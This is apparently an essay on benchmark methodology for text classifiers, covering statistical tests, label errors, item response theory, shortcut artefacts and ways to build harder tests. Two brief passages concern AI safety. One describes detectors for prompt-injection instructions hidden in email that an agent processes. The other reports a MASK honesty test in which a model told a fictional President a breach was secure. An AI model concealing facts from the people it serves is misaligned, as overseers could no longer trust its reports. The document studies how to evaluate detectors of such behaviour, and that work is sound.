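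The formula works badly on small tests, especially near the maximum. If a model gets 98 of 100 texts right, its interval extends above 100%, and if it gets all 100 right, the interval has zero width, as if its accuracy were known exactly. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Their paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 96.3% to 100% for a perfect score on 100 texts.

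### Two models on the same texts

Suppose models A and B both classify the same 7,600 texts, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 7,497 | 50 |
| A wrong | 27 | 26 |

A's accuracy is 99.3% and B's is 99.0%. Their separate intervals overlap, which could suggest that the difference is due to chance. But both models faced the same texts, so McNemar's test gives a better answer by using only the 77 texts on which exactly one model was right. If the models were equally accurate, each of these texts would be equally likely to favour either one. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

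(b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 27)² / 77 = 6.87

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value this high about 0.9% of the time. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) compares two classifiers using a correction for small samples, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. Here, the corrected value is 6.29 and the probability is 1.2%, so A is very probably better on texts of this kind, though only by 0.3 points.

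On a test of 1,000 texts, the same accuracies would mean that one model makes seven errors and the other ten. If the models share no errors, they disagree on 17 texts, and 17 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 7 about 63% of the time. The evidence for the model with fewer errors is strongest if all seven of its errors are also among the other's ten. The models then disagree on only three texts, all in its favour, but three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. This test therefore can't show which model is better, however the errors overlap.

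Scores near the maximum can still reveal a difference between models if the difference is large enough and the test has enough texts. Verma's two best linear models disagreed on 19 of 7,766 articles, with one right on 11 and the other on 8. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 65% of the time. Both models misclassified the same 60 other articles. But McNemar's test found a clear difference between the better of the two and logistic regression, whose F1 was about one point lower.

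### When the labels are wrong

If a share e of the test labels is wrong, a perfect classifier scores 1 − e, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels.

This has happened on RVL-CDIP, the benchmark of scanned pages. Its 400,000 pages come from lawsuits against US tobacco companies, and the task is to sort them into 16 types, such as letter, memo and invoice. The 2023 estimate that 8.1% of the labels are wrong came from a sample. *Revising RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) reported 12% from a new audit. A few months later, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reported 10.5%, after seven volunteers had spent about two years checking every page. The best reported model, LayoutLLM, has an error rate of only 1.2%.

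Comparing 10.5% with 1.2% exaggerates the problem, because the 10.5% includes pages where a perfect classifier could still match the label. Of the 40,000 test pages, 2,511 fit none of the 16 types, 640 fit more than one, including the type on their label, and 1,166 clearly belong to a different type. If a perfect classifier happened to match the labels on all but those 1,166 pages, it would score 97.1%. LayoutLLM's 98.8% corresponds to about 480 errors. Even if all of these were on the 1,166 mislabelled pages, the model matched the incorrect label on the other 686 (59%).

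Larson and Leach measured this directly for models they trained themselves. LayoutLMv3, a transformer that uses a page's words, layout and image, predicted the original wrong label on 75.8% of the 1,166 pages and the corrected one on 15.7%. A linear support vector machine with TF-IDF predicted the wrong label on only 56.8%. Correcting the test labels and dropping the pages with no single clear label therefore helped the simpler model more, cutting LayoutLMv3's lead from 5.9 points to 3.4. A linear classifier using TF-IDF and image features rose from fifth to second among 15 trained models, 0.1 points behind the leader.

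Many of the labelling mistakes follow a pattern, so models can learn them. For example, 84% of the "letters" that the reviewers relabelled were memos. Some test pages also contain clues to their original label. Identification codes added during the lawsuits appear on 92% of the pages, and a classifier using only features of these codes was 69% accurate. A placeholder reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" appears on 54 test pages, 43 of them labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach checked classified every one of these pages as an advertisement.

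Some of the "wrong" labels are open to dispute. RVL-CDIP came without category definitions, so the reviewers had to write their own, and they say the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear. On a sample of 1,500 pages, their agreement was good but not perfect (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74).

Wrong labels can also hide real failures, since it is easy to blame a model's last few errors on the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked for such failures by cleaning up examples from fifteen benchmarks, and found that the leading language models of the time still failed some elementary-level maths problems.

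### How much an easy item reveals

Even with perfect labels, a text that almost every system classifies correctly does little to separate them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this precise. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version in which the probability that a system gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

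Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weaker systems from stronger ones. The item's Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much the item helps to estimate θ. For systems of similar ability, an item that half of them get right has an information of 0.25a². If 99% get it right, the information is 0.0099a², about 25 times less. About 7,600 such easy items would measure ability as precisely as 300 items that half the systems get right.

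Accuracy on the 7,600 texts is precise to within 0.2 points, but near the maximum a large difference in ability changes accuracy only slightly. With a = 1, one extra unit of ability raises accuracy from 50% to 73%, but from 99% only to 99.6%.

Items that are too easy for strong systems may still be useful for testing weak ones. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a language model's progress during training, the most informative items changed from very easy to very hard. They therefore chose items to suit each model's estimated ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this gave more valid and less variable results than a random selection with fifty times as many items.

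A large benchmark can therefore contain a much smaller useful test. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that on three safety benchmarks, including SafetyBench, a few items carry most of the information about a typical model. But it would be risky to delete every item whose estimated information is close to zero. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) finds that the usual estimates fall to almost nothing for many items, especially when the model is very strong or very weak. Allowing for uncertainty about each item's difficulty largely prevents this.

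### Mastery or a shortcut?

Akhtar and colleagues built an index from leaderboard scores and found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks are saturated. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the standard error of that gap. It equals 1 when the two models tie, and 29 of the benchmarks scored at least 0.7.

The result depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of test items with its square root. Suppose the first and fifth models score 99.3% and 99.0% on 7,600 texts. Using the square root, about 87, the index is 0.95, or "very high" saturation. Using the full 7,600, it would be 0.02, or "low". When they used the full number of items for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories, although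 the benchmarks ranked in a similar order. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer test items tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks had private test data. Benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong labels or overlap between training and test data, were more often saturated. But they were also older on average, so the problems may not have caused the saturation.

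The index uses only the top models' scores, so it can't show whether they have mastered the task. Testing that requires texts on which the suspected shortcut no longer works. Larson and Leach used 1,002 recent documents of the same 16 types from outside the tobacco archive, without its identification codes or any copies of training pages. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained on the original labels and on the corrected ones. In the corrected columns, the benchmark's test labels are corrected too.

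| Model | Original labels: benchmark | Original labels: new documents | Corrected labels: benchmark | Corrected labels: new documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, linear | 88.9 | 84.6 | 93.4 | 85.7 |
| DiT, image only | 92.8 | 71.2 | 95.9 | 86.9 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8 | 83.7 | 97.5 | 97.2 |

With the original labels, DiT beats the word-count model on the benchmark but scores 13 points below it on the new documents. DistilBERT showed a similar reversal on unfamiliar subjects in the ISOT corpus. The new documents don't seem inherently harder, since SigLIP 2, an image model with no training on RVL-CDIP, got 93.1% of them right but only 54.0% of the benchmark's test pages.

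LayoutLMv3 trained on corrected labels is much closer to mastering the task, because its accuracy is almost the same on both sets. Nearly all of its improvement on the new documents came from handwritten pages. The models trained on the original labels got between 16% and 31% of these right, compared with 93% after the correction. The improvement suggests that the reviewers' corrections reflected more than personal preference, although the evidence comes from one fairly small set of documents.

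DiT improved too, but it still scores nine points lower on the new documents than on the benchmark. Two models can therefore both score above 95% on the same test even if only one of them does as well on other documents.

### Uses for an easy test

A benchmark that can no longer rank the best systems can still show when a system has become worse. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and need to know whether this has damaged it. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's test to check only whether the new version is worse. If the new version gets five texts wrong that the old version got right, and corrects none of the old errors, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. This works even if the old version scored 99%, because only the changed answers matter. In experiments with language models,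 the method could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3 points with confidence.

Kübler and colleagues nevertheless recommend removing items whose results are unlikely to change, because running them costs money and adds no evidence. They cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, almost in half while keeping most of the items whose results changed. Such savings matter less for a word-count classifier, which can process thousands of texts in seconds. Easy items can also reveal serious faults, such as a bug that deletes half of every text.

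An easy test can also help with choosing a cheaper model. In the example with ten errors against seven on 1,000 texts, the result limits how much worse the cheaper model is likely to be, though it doesn't prove that the two are equally good. If they share no errors, the difference is 0.3 points plus or minus 0.8, so the cheaper model is probably at most 1.1 points worse. A company sorting support emails might accept that for much lower costs. But the limit applies only to texts like those in the test, and the results for DiT show how much larger the loss can be elsewhere.

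For a similar reason, Larson and Leach argue against abandoning RVL-CDIP. They think a shared test with known flaws is more useful than none, and recommend using their corrected version together with documents from other sources. Their argument is stronger for comparisons within one study than between studies. RVL-CDIP contains only images, so each research team chooses its own software to extract the words. In one comparison, the TF-IDF classifier scored 82.0% with one text-recognition program and 90.2% with another, while the reported scores of successive LayoutLM versions differ by less than one point.

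## Checks to run before claiming progress

A new model's high score means little until you know what much simpler methods would score on the same test. Finding out takes little computing time. Verma's 20 experiments with linear models took about 12 minutes in total on one ordinary processor. Baselines that ignore most of the text are a sensible place to start, because a surprising result from them affects how you should interpret every later result.

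### Baselines that see little of the input

The first check is to compare the model with a baseline that gives every test text the most common label in the training data, using the measure you plan to report. A model that barely beats this baseline has learned very little. The baseline's score is easy to underestimate when the measure is F1. If a share p of the test texts is positive, always answering "positive" has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), or 0.67 on a balanced test.

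A single baseline can also be too weak if a test mixes several kinds of question. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that ask questions about images or videos. In one of them, VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Finding the most common answer for each question type would reveal this.

The next check is to train a classifier on only the number of words and characters in each text. A score well above the majority-class baseline is a warning sign unless the label is related to length, as it would be if the task were to find detailed answers. Comparing average lengths can miss the problem. In ISOT, the average lengths of genuine and fake articles differ by only about 10%, but 835 fake articles and one genuine article have a body of under 50 characters. The check should include a decision tree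 as well as a linear classifier, because a linear classifier can't learn that one class contains both the shortest and the longest texts.

The next check is to train only on the metadata, such as the date, author, website section and file name. A near-perfect score, like the one from ISOT's subject field, shows that the classes were easy to separate by origin. This matters even if your model never sees these fields, because the text may contain the same clues in another form. A low score can be falsely reassuring if the software treats each date as a separate category, because it then can't learn that one class is older than the other.

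If the input has several parts, one check is to train a model on each part that should not be enough by itself, such as an answer without its question. If the model clearly beats always guessing the most common class, that needs an explanation. Asking an existing language model to answer from the partial input, without further training, is a different test and can give a different result. Brown and colleagues gave an open language model, Qwen2-7B, multiple-choice questions without the images or videos. They then trained it on four fifths of the test questions and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been held out once. The table shows the average probability it assigned to the correct option, in per cent.

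| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench and MMStar look equally sound until a model is trained on their questions. Training then shows how much of VSI-Bench a model can learn from patterns in the questions. Some of the improvement from training may come from overlapping scenes, because Brown and colleagues split the questions at random, so questions about the same scene could be in both the training and test sets.

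MMMU, a test of specialist knowledge, has a different weakness. Without the images, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but Qwen2-7B gained almost nothing in average probability from training on the other questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that models mostly answer these questions from knowledge they already have. The contrast is less sharp if you count correct answers, since Qwen2-7B's accuracy rose by 5.4 points.

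A high partial-input score is evidence about the dataset, not about models that see the whole input. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested natural language inference models on examples whose contexts had been edited so that a model seeing only the hypothesis would get them wrong. Models given the full input got most of them right. The paper therefore treats a high partial-input score as a warning that models might be ignoring the context.

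The last baseline is a word-count model trained on the full input. It uses TF-IDF on single words and word pairs, with logistic regression or a linear support vector machine, and the same data split as the new model. The inverse document frequencies should come from the training texts only, so that no information about the test texts gets into the features. If this baseline comes within a point or two of the new model, the new model's extra abilities contribute little on this test. That may be because the task depends mostly on vocabulary, as with the Reuters topics in R8, or because the dataset has artefacts.

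The baseline deserves as much tuning as the new model, because a carelessly tuned baseline makes any new model look good. Short character sequences are also worth adding to the baseline, since they can catch formatting cues such as the line wrapping in human-written abstracts.

### Which words the model uses

If word counts do well, the next step is to rank the words for each class by weight times average TF-IDF value, and to read some of the texts that contain the top 50. Weight alone is not enough, because a word that occurs in one text in 1,000 can change at most one decision in 1,000. Photo credits, weekdays and publishers' names are a bad sign unless they would still predict the label when the classifier is in use. Words that usually occur together split the weight between them, so a strong cue can rank low. The z test described earlier may give a different list, because it doesn't measure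 how much the classifier uses a word.

The next check is to delete the top 10, 100 and 1,000 words, retraining the model each time. The word pairs that contain them should be deleted too, or "getty images" will remain after "getty" is gone. A sudden drop in the score after the first few deletions suggests a leaked name or tag. A slow decline, as on ISOT, means the evidence is spread over many words, but both house style and ordinary topic vocabulary can produce this pattern. Some of the loss comes from having fewer words, which you can estimate by deleting the same number of random words of similar frequency.

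The next check is to plot the score against the number of training texts, using several random samples of each size. Verma recommends reporting the score for 1% to 2% of the training data, and considers a near-maximum score at that size a sign of superficial evidence. Such a score is a good reason to investigate, although a classifier can learn real differences in topic just as quickly. It helps to report the number of texts as well as the percentage, because 1% of the training data is 1,200 texts for AG News and 21 for the Spanish clickbait dataset TA1C. If the word-count model's score is still rising when it reaches the full training set, some of the new model's lead may come from needing fewer examples.

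### Copies, word order and faulty code

Researchers can find exact duplicates by converting all texts to lower case, standardising the spaces and counting the test texts that also occur in the training set. A common method for near duplicates is to list every three-word sequence in each text, then divide the number of sequences two texts share by the number of distinct sequences across both.

The right threshold depends on the length of the texts. If two 400-word articles differ in one word near the middle, they share 395 of 401 sequences, a similarity of 0.985. "Storm closes airport in northern Spain" and "Storm closes airport in southern Spain" also differ in one word, but they share only two of six sequences, a similarity of 0.33. A threshold suitable for articles would miss this pair, though the headlines might describe different storms.

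Even a large share of copies may have only a small effect on the score. If accuracy is A and a share d of the test texts are copies, accuracy on the other texts is at least (A − d)/(1 − d), the value if the model got every copy right. With 95% accuracy and 20% copies, this minimum is 93.75%, so the copies raised the score by at most 1.25 points. It is still better to remove them and report the new score.

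To find out how much a transformer gains from word order, researchers can train and test it on texts whose words have been shuffled. If its score barely falls, its lead over word counts must come mainly from something else, such as knowing which words have similar meanings. Without retraining on shuffled text, a transformer may do badly simply because the input is unfamiliar. A small loss doesn't prove that a model ignores order in normal text, because it may be able to work out the original order from the shuffled words. For example, "bit postman the dog the" is much more likely to be about a dog biting a postman than the reverse.

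A final check tests the code by randomly shuffling the labels among the texts and repeating the whole experiment, including the selection of features and settings. Accuracy should fall to about the majority class's share of the texts, and ROC-AUC to about 0.5. On a balanced test set of 1,000 texts, accuracy between 47% and 53% is normal. A clearly higher score means the code is leaking information about the test labels to the model, perhaps because it used the whole dataset to choose the most predictive words.

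Verma's code passed this test on ISOT, but passing is no evidence against artefacts. The test also misses duplicates, because copies of the same text usually get different random labels. It can detect them if all copies of a text get the same random label.

### How many bits a model gets from the text

Accuracy is hard to compare between datasets because always guessing the most common class scores differently on each. Accuracy also gives a confident correct answer the same credit as a lucky guess. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) instead measures how much a text helps a given family of models, V, to predict its label. A family might be all word-count classifiers, or all the models that fine-tuning BERT could produce. The choice of family matters because an encrypted text, for example, still contains its original information,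 but BERT can use almost none of it.

The formula is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where X is the text and Y is the label. Each H is an average of −log₂(probability of the correct label), using the best model in the family. For H_V(Y) the model gets an empty input, and for H_V(Y | X) it gets the text. In practice, you train one model with the texts and another with empty inputs, then compare them on texts that neither has seen.

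Suppose the test set has four headlines, two about sport and two about politics. With an empty input, neither family can do better than giving each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −log₂(0.5) = 1 bit per headline. The table shows how much the text reduces this loss for invented models.

| Headline | Word counts: probability of correct label | Gain in bits | Transformer: probability of correct label | Gain in bits |
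|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.848 | 0.95 | 0.926 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.678 | 0.90 | 0.848 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.263 | 0.80 | 0.678 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.737 | 0.70 | 0.485 |
| Average | | 0.263 | | 0.734 |

The averages estimate the V-usable information. No model family could gain more than 1 bit here, so the text is much more useful to the transformer than to the word-count model. The gain on headline 4 is negative because the word-count model would have done better without the text.

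The gains for single texts can also help find wrong labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the texts with the lowest gains were mislabeled, such as "Cynthia chewed", which a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences lists as ungrammatical.

SNLI has three about equally common labels, so a model can gain at most log₂(3) = 1.58 bits of information about the label. Averaged over the labels, BERT gained 1.19 bits from the full input, 1.11 with the words shuffled and 0.57 from the hypothesis alone. It gained nothing from the premise alone, as you'd expect when each premise comes with one hypothesis for each label. So for BERT, nearly all the usable information in SNLI remains after shuffling, and about half of it is in the hypothesis alone.

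Ethayarajh and colleagues tested BERT on a dataset of hate speech. It gained 0.724 bits of information about the label from the full posts, and 0.490 bits when they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words. Slurs are partly what the label is about, so this isn't simply an artefact. But a model that relies on slurs could easily miss hateful posts that contain none.

The measure of usable information depends on how well you train the models. After ten rounds of training on SNLI, usable information had fallen to its lowest level while accuracy was only slightly below its peak. Estimates from small datasets are also unreliable. A claim of progress needs estimates for both the simpler and the larger model family, because the difference between them is what the larger model adds. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that there is no need to test simpler families, because the task should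 be at least as easy for a larger family that includes them. That is reasonable for measuring a dataset's difficulty, but it doesn't show how much the larger model adds.

### Leaving out whole sources

The next step is to split the data by publisher, author or original dataset, so that no source appears in both the training and test sets. A much lower score on this split than on a random one is a warning sign. The development texts should also come from separate sources, because DistilBERT's failure on ISOT did not show up on texts from the training sources.

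This split can make a model look worse or better than it is. F1 may fall partly because the class balance changed, as it did on ISOT, while ROC-AUC can stay high even when the threshold is badly placed. On ISOT's new subjects, Verma's best linear model still had a ROC-AUC of 0.987, although 30% of the articles it flagged were genuine. If every publisher has only one class, the split removes the effect of individual house styles but not of habits shared by all the publishers in a class.

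If a benchmark combines several datasets, you can test a classifier on each dataset after training it only on the others. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or instructions hidden in an email that an AI agent will process. The benchmark had about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and the main classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Its ROC-AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. The chance of ranking a malicious prompt below a harmless one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

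When the training data excluded other prompts from the test dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. With three other language models, ROC-AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to know the label. Fomin could identify the dataset with 86% to 97% accuracy, depending on the activations used. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a substantial share of both classes.

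The 0.912 is only approximate. It pools the scores of separately trained classifiers, and if some give generally higher scores than others, the pooled ROC-AUC falls even when each one ranks its own prompts well. On the other hand, 10.5% of prompts, all harmless, were exact copies across datasets, which could inflate the score. Leaving out whole datasets can't eliminate this leak, as Fomin writes it does, because the copy in another dataset stays in the training data. As Fomin acknowledges, the test is also too easy if the datasets were built with similar methods.

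The hardest check is to test the model on a dataset that other people built from other sources. A score near chance is alarming, but it may be low because the new dataset defines the classes differently or contains much shorter texts, as LIAR does. As with BERT on the Kaggle news articles, it is fairer to compare the score with that of a model trained on the new dataset.

### When word counts do badly

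McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, reported a word-count baseline that performed clearly worse than their method. They trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect messages to a chatbot in situations where serious harm was possible, such as a medical emergency. GPT-4o wrote the training messages. The probe's ROC-AUC was above 0.99 on new GPT-4o messages and averaged 0.916 on six external datasets, which included medical reports and social media posts.

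McKenzie and colleagues trained several word-count classifiers on the same messages as the probe and reported the best one, TF-IDF with a support vector machine. It did far worse than the probe on the external datasets. Results from the training data alone would have been less clear, because a bag-of-words classifier was right 88.9% of the time there, using words such as "crisis" for high stakes and "delightful" and "whiskers" for low stakes.

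This is good evidence that the probe uses more than word counts, but it still responds to individual words. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and its classification changed when the researchers removed "emergency". GPT-4o also labelled the external datasets, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. When people checked samples of these labels, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.

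A weak word-count score does not prove that a dataset is clean. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) makes the same point about partial-input baselines, whose failure rules out only one kind of flaw. Adding a single word to the hypothesis let a model solve 15% of SNLI's "hard" pairs. Word counts can similarly miss formatting and combinations of words that a transformer can learn.

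They also can't show that a label means something different from its name. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a prompt from MASK, a test of honesty in language models, that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK's rules count this as dishonest, though Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. A detector trained on such labels might learn to recognise role-play, even if it scored far higher than word counts. Reading a sample of the texts alongside their labels can catch this.

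### From results to likely causes

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Length or metadata alone scores well | The builder collected or wrote the classes differently | The cue is relevant and available in use |
| Part of the input scores well | Writing habits or a leaked label | General knowledge is enough to answer |
| Word counts score near the maximum, then drop after a few deletions | A leaked name or tag | A few decisive topic words |
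| Word counts score near the maximum, decline slowly with deletions and hold up on new sources | The task is about vocabulary | The new sources share the artefact |
| Word counts score near the maximum, decline slowly with deletions and drop on new sources | House style or subject differences between sources | Different class balance or labelling |
| The score falls when you remove copied texts | Memorisation | The copied texts were easier |
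| Random labels score clearly above guessing | An error in the code | An unlucky run |
| Word counts do badly; the new model does well, but not on new sources | An artefact that word counts miss | The new sources define the classes differently |
| Word counts do badly; the new model does well, including on new sources | Real progress | Labels that don't mean what their name suggests |

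## Building a test that word counts cannot solve

The checks in the previous section find artefacts in a finished dataset, but it is often easier to avoid artefacts while building the dataset. If the labels are news topics, word counts should do well on a fair test, and changing the test until they fail would turn it into a test of something else. Making the test harder for word counts makes sense when the task should require more than vocabulary, or when the words that predict the labels do so because of how the builder gathered the texts.

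### Matching the classes at collection

The simplest protection is to take every class from the same publishers, dates and formats. In an invented example, a test builder wants clickbait and ordinary headlines from three publishers on two subjects, and has raters label 500 headlines from each publisher on each subject.

| Publisher | Subject | Clickbait found | Ordinary found | Kept from each class |
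|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Politics | 40 | 460 | 40 |
| A | Entertainment | 150 | 350 | 150 |
| B | Politics | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| B | Entertainment | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| C | Politics | 60 | 440 | 60 |
| C | Entertainment | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Total | | 850 | 2,150 | 750 |

If the builder balanced the classes by keeping all 850 clickbait headlines and a random 850 of the ordinary ones, the publisher and subject would still predict the label. Guessing the more common class for each combination of the two would be right about 68% of the time, without reading the headlines. Keeping equal numbers of clickbait and ordinary headlines in each combination reduces that to 50%. The combinations can differ in size, because knowing the publisher doesn't help predict the label as long as half of its headlines on each subject are clickbait.

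The builder can also match dates by pairing each clickbait headline with an ordinary one from the same row and week. Every headline should go through the same cleaning code. For a source-disjoint split, the builder can train a model on two publishers and test it on the third, then repeat this until each publisher has been the test set once. A real dataset needs more than three publishers, since one unusual publisher could change the result.

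Matching leaves half of the 3,000 labelled headlines unused, and finding 100 clickbait headlines in publisher A's politics section would mean labelling about 1,250. Webis avoided both problems by keeping the natural mix of classes, so the publisher remained a weak cue in its corpus. A matched test also has far more clickbait than a real news feed, so its precision and F1 don't apply directly to real use.

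Matching also works only for properties that the builder records. If one columnist writes most of publisher A's clickbait, a model can learn that columnist's style. The matching in LAION-MI covered other differences between the classes but missed rare characters in the captions.

Some combinations hardly exist. A news agency publishes few false stories, and The Onion publishes no serious news. The builder then has to write the missing texts, as Devbunova did by having a language model rewrite real chatbot requests as benchmark questions. Rewriting can leave traces, so the new texts need the same checks as the rest. If nobody can supply the missing combination, it is more honest to describe the task as recognising the source.

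Differences in format are easier to remove. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that standardising the formatting before training helped RoBERTa detect machine-written text in other collections, but lowered macro-F1 by about 0.22 on the three arXiv collections themselves. They also tried leaving the formatting unchanged and giving less weight to training texts that surface features could already classify, but this was more complicated and less effective than correcting the data. On one arXiv collection, those features could classify nearly every text, so almost all the texts lost their weight and the models ended up giving every text the same label.

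### Edits that change the label

Matching can't remove the habits of people who write examples on request. One remedy is to have them start from an existing text and edit only what is needed to change its label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked paid workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. One worker changed a review's "worst" to "wildest" and its rating from 3 stars to 8.

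The edits are meant to remove any correlation between the label and the text that workers leave unchanged. Suppose "romantic" occurs in 60 positive reviews and 40 negative ones. If the workers reverse the sentiment of all 100 reviews without changing that word, the edited versions contain it in 40 positive reviews and 60 negative ones. Across both versions, it occurs in 100 reviews with each label, so its presence alone does not help predict the label.

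The table shows accuracy in per cent on 488 original test reviews and their edited versions. The linear support vector machine and naive Bayes both used TF-IDF.

| Training reviews | Support vector machine: original | Support vector machine: edited | Naive Bayes: original | Naive Bayes: edited | BERT: original | BERT: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
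| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 50.9 | 88.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 91.2 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

After training on original reviews, the word-count models did no better than guessing on the edited ones, while BERT lost only about five points. But the word-count models classified the edited reviews easily once their training data included some, so editing the reviews was not enough to make a test that word counts can't solve. When workers made a negative review positive, the words they removed most often included "bad" and "worst", and those they added included "great" and "best". A word-count model can learn to rely on these words once it has seen enough edits.

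A word-count classifier did better on the edited reviews than on the originals, scoring 91.2% against 80.0% when trained and tested on the same kind of review. The workers probably used a narrower range of phrases than the original reviewers. Naive Bayes also distinguished edited reviews from originals 69% of the time, so the edited reviews had a style of their own.

Edits gave a stronger guarantee on SNLI, because workers could change the premise without changing the hypothesis. They edited each premise twice, once for each of the other two labels. A neural network that Kaushik and colleagues trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone was right 69.0% of the time on ordinary pairs and 15.4% on pairs with edited premises. It did worse than guessing on the edited pairs because none of them kept the original label. When trained on edited pairs, the network scored 34.2% on such pairs, about the same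 as always giving the most common label.

Workers took about five minutes per review and four per sentence, and the whole study cost $10,778. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) automates the job by replacing the words that determine the label with antonyms and reversing the label. This is cheap, but swapping "good" for "bad" is an edit that a word-count model can learn.

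### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used similar edits only for testing. They recommend that the people who built a dataset take some of its test examples and make small changes that usually reverse the label. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every example right. A rule that depends only on the publisher, or on words the editor didn't change, gives the same answer for the original and the edit, so it fails every set whose labels differ.

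The table shows results, in per cent, for four of the ten datasets. The models were strong for 2020, and the people tested had not written the edits. The task in PERSPECTRUM is to decide whether a statement supports a claim, and the task in the last two datasets is to answer questions about a passage.

| Dataset | Model: original | Model: edited | Model: consistency | People: original | People: edited |
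|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

People did almost equally well on both versions of the film reviews, so the edits had not simply made the reviews harder to understand. On Quoref, people scored nearly seven points lower on the edited version, which suggests that greater difficulty explains part of the model's 15-point drop.

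Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples would take about 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues preferred experts to paid workers because experts know which skills a dataset should test. Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that experts may concentrate on phenomena that researchers already study. Starting from existing test examples limits this problem, because the texts still come from the original collection.

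An editor can also leave some of the relevant comments unchanged. A review may praise both the acting and the plot, and the editor may reverse only the comment about the acting. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) notes that this can easily happen if editors follow simple patterns. When the edited reviews are used for training, unchanged praise such as "clever plot" occurs with both labels, and a model may learn to ignore it. When they are used for testing, a model can pass without understanding comments on the plot. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has the intended skill.

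### Pairs with identical word counts

Some edits will always defeat a model that counts single words, whatever its training data. If every test pair has the same words but opposite labels, like "City beat United" and "United beat City", the model's accuracy is exactly 50% and its consistency is zero.

A classifier that counts word pairs can still tell such headlines apart, so the builder should run one as a baseline too. The test is also narrow. It suits tasks about who did what to whom, but not sorting news by topic, because rearranging the words of a typical football headline cannot turn it into political news.

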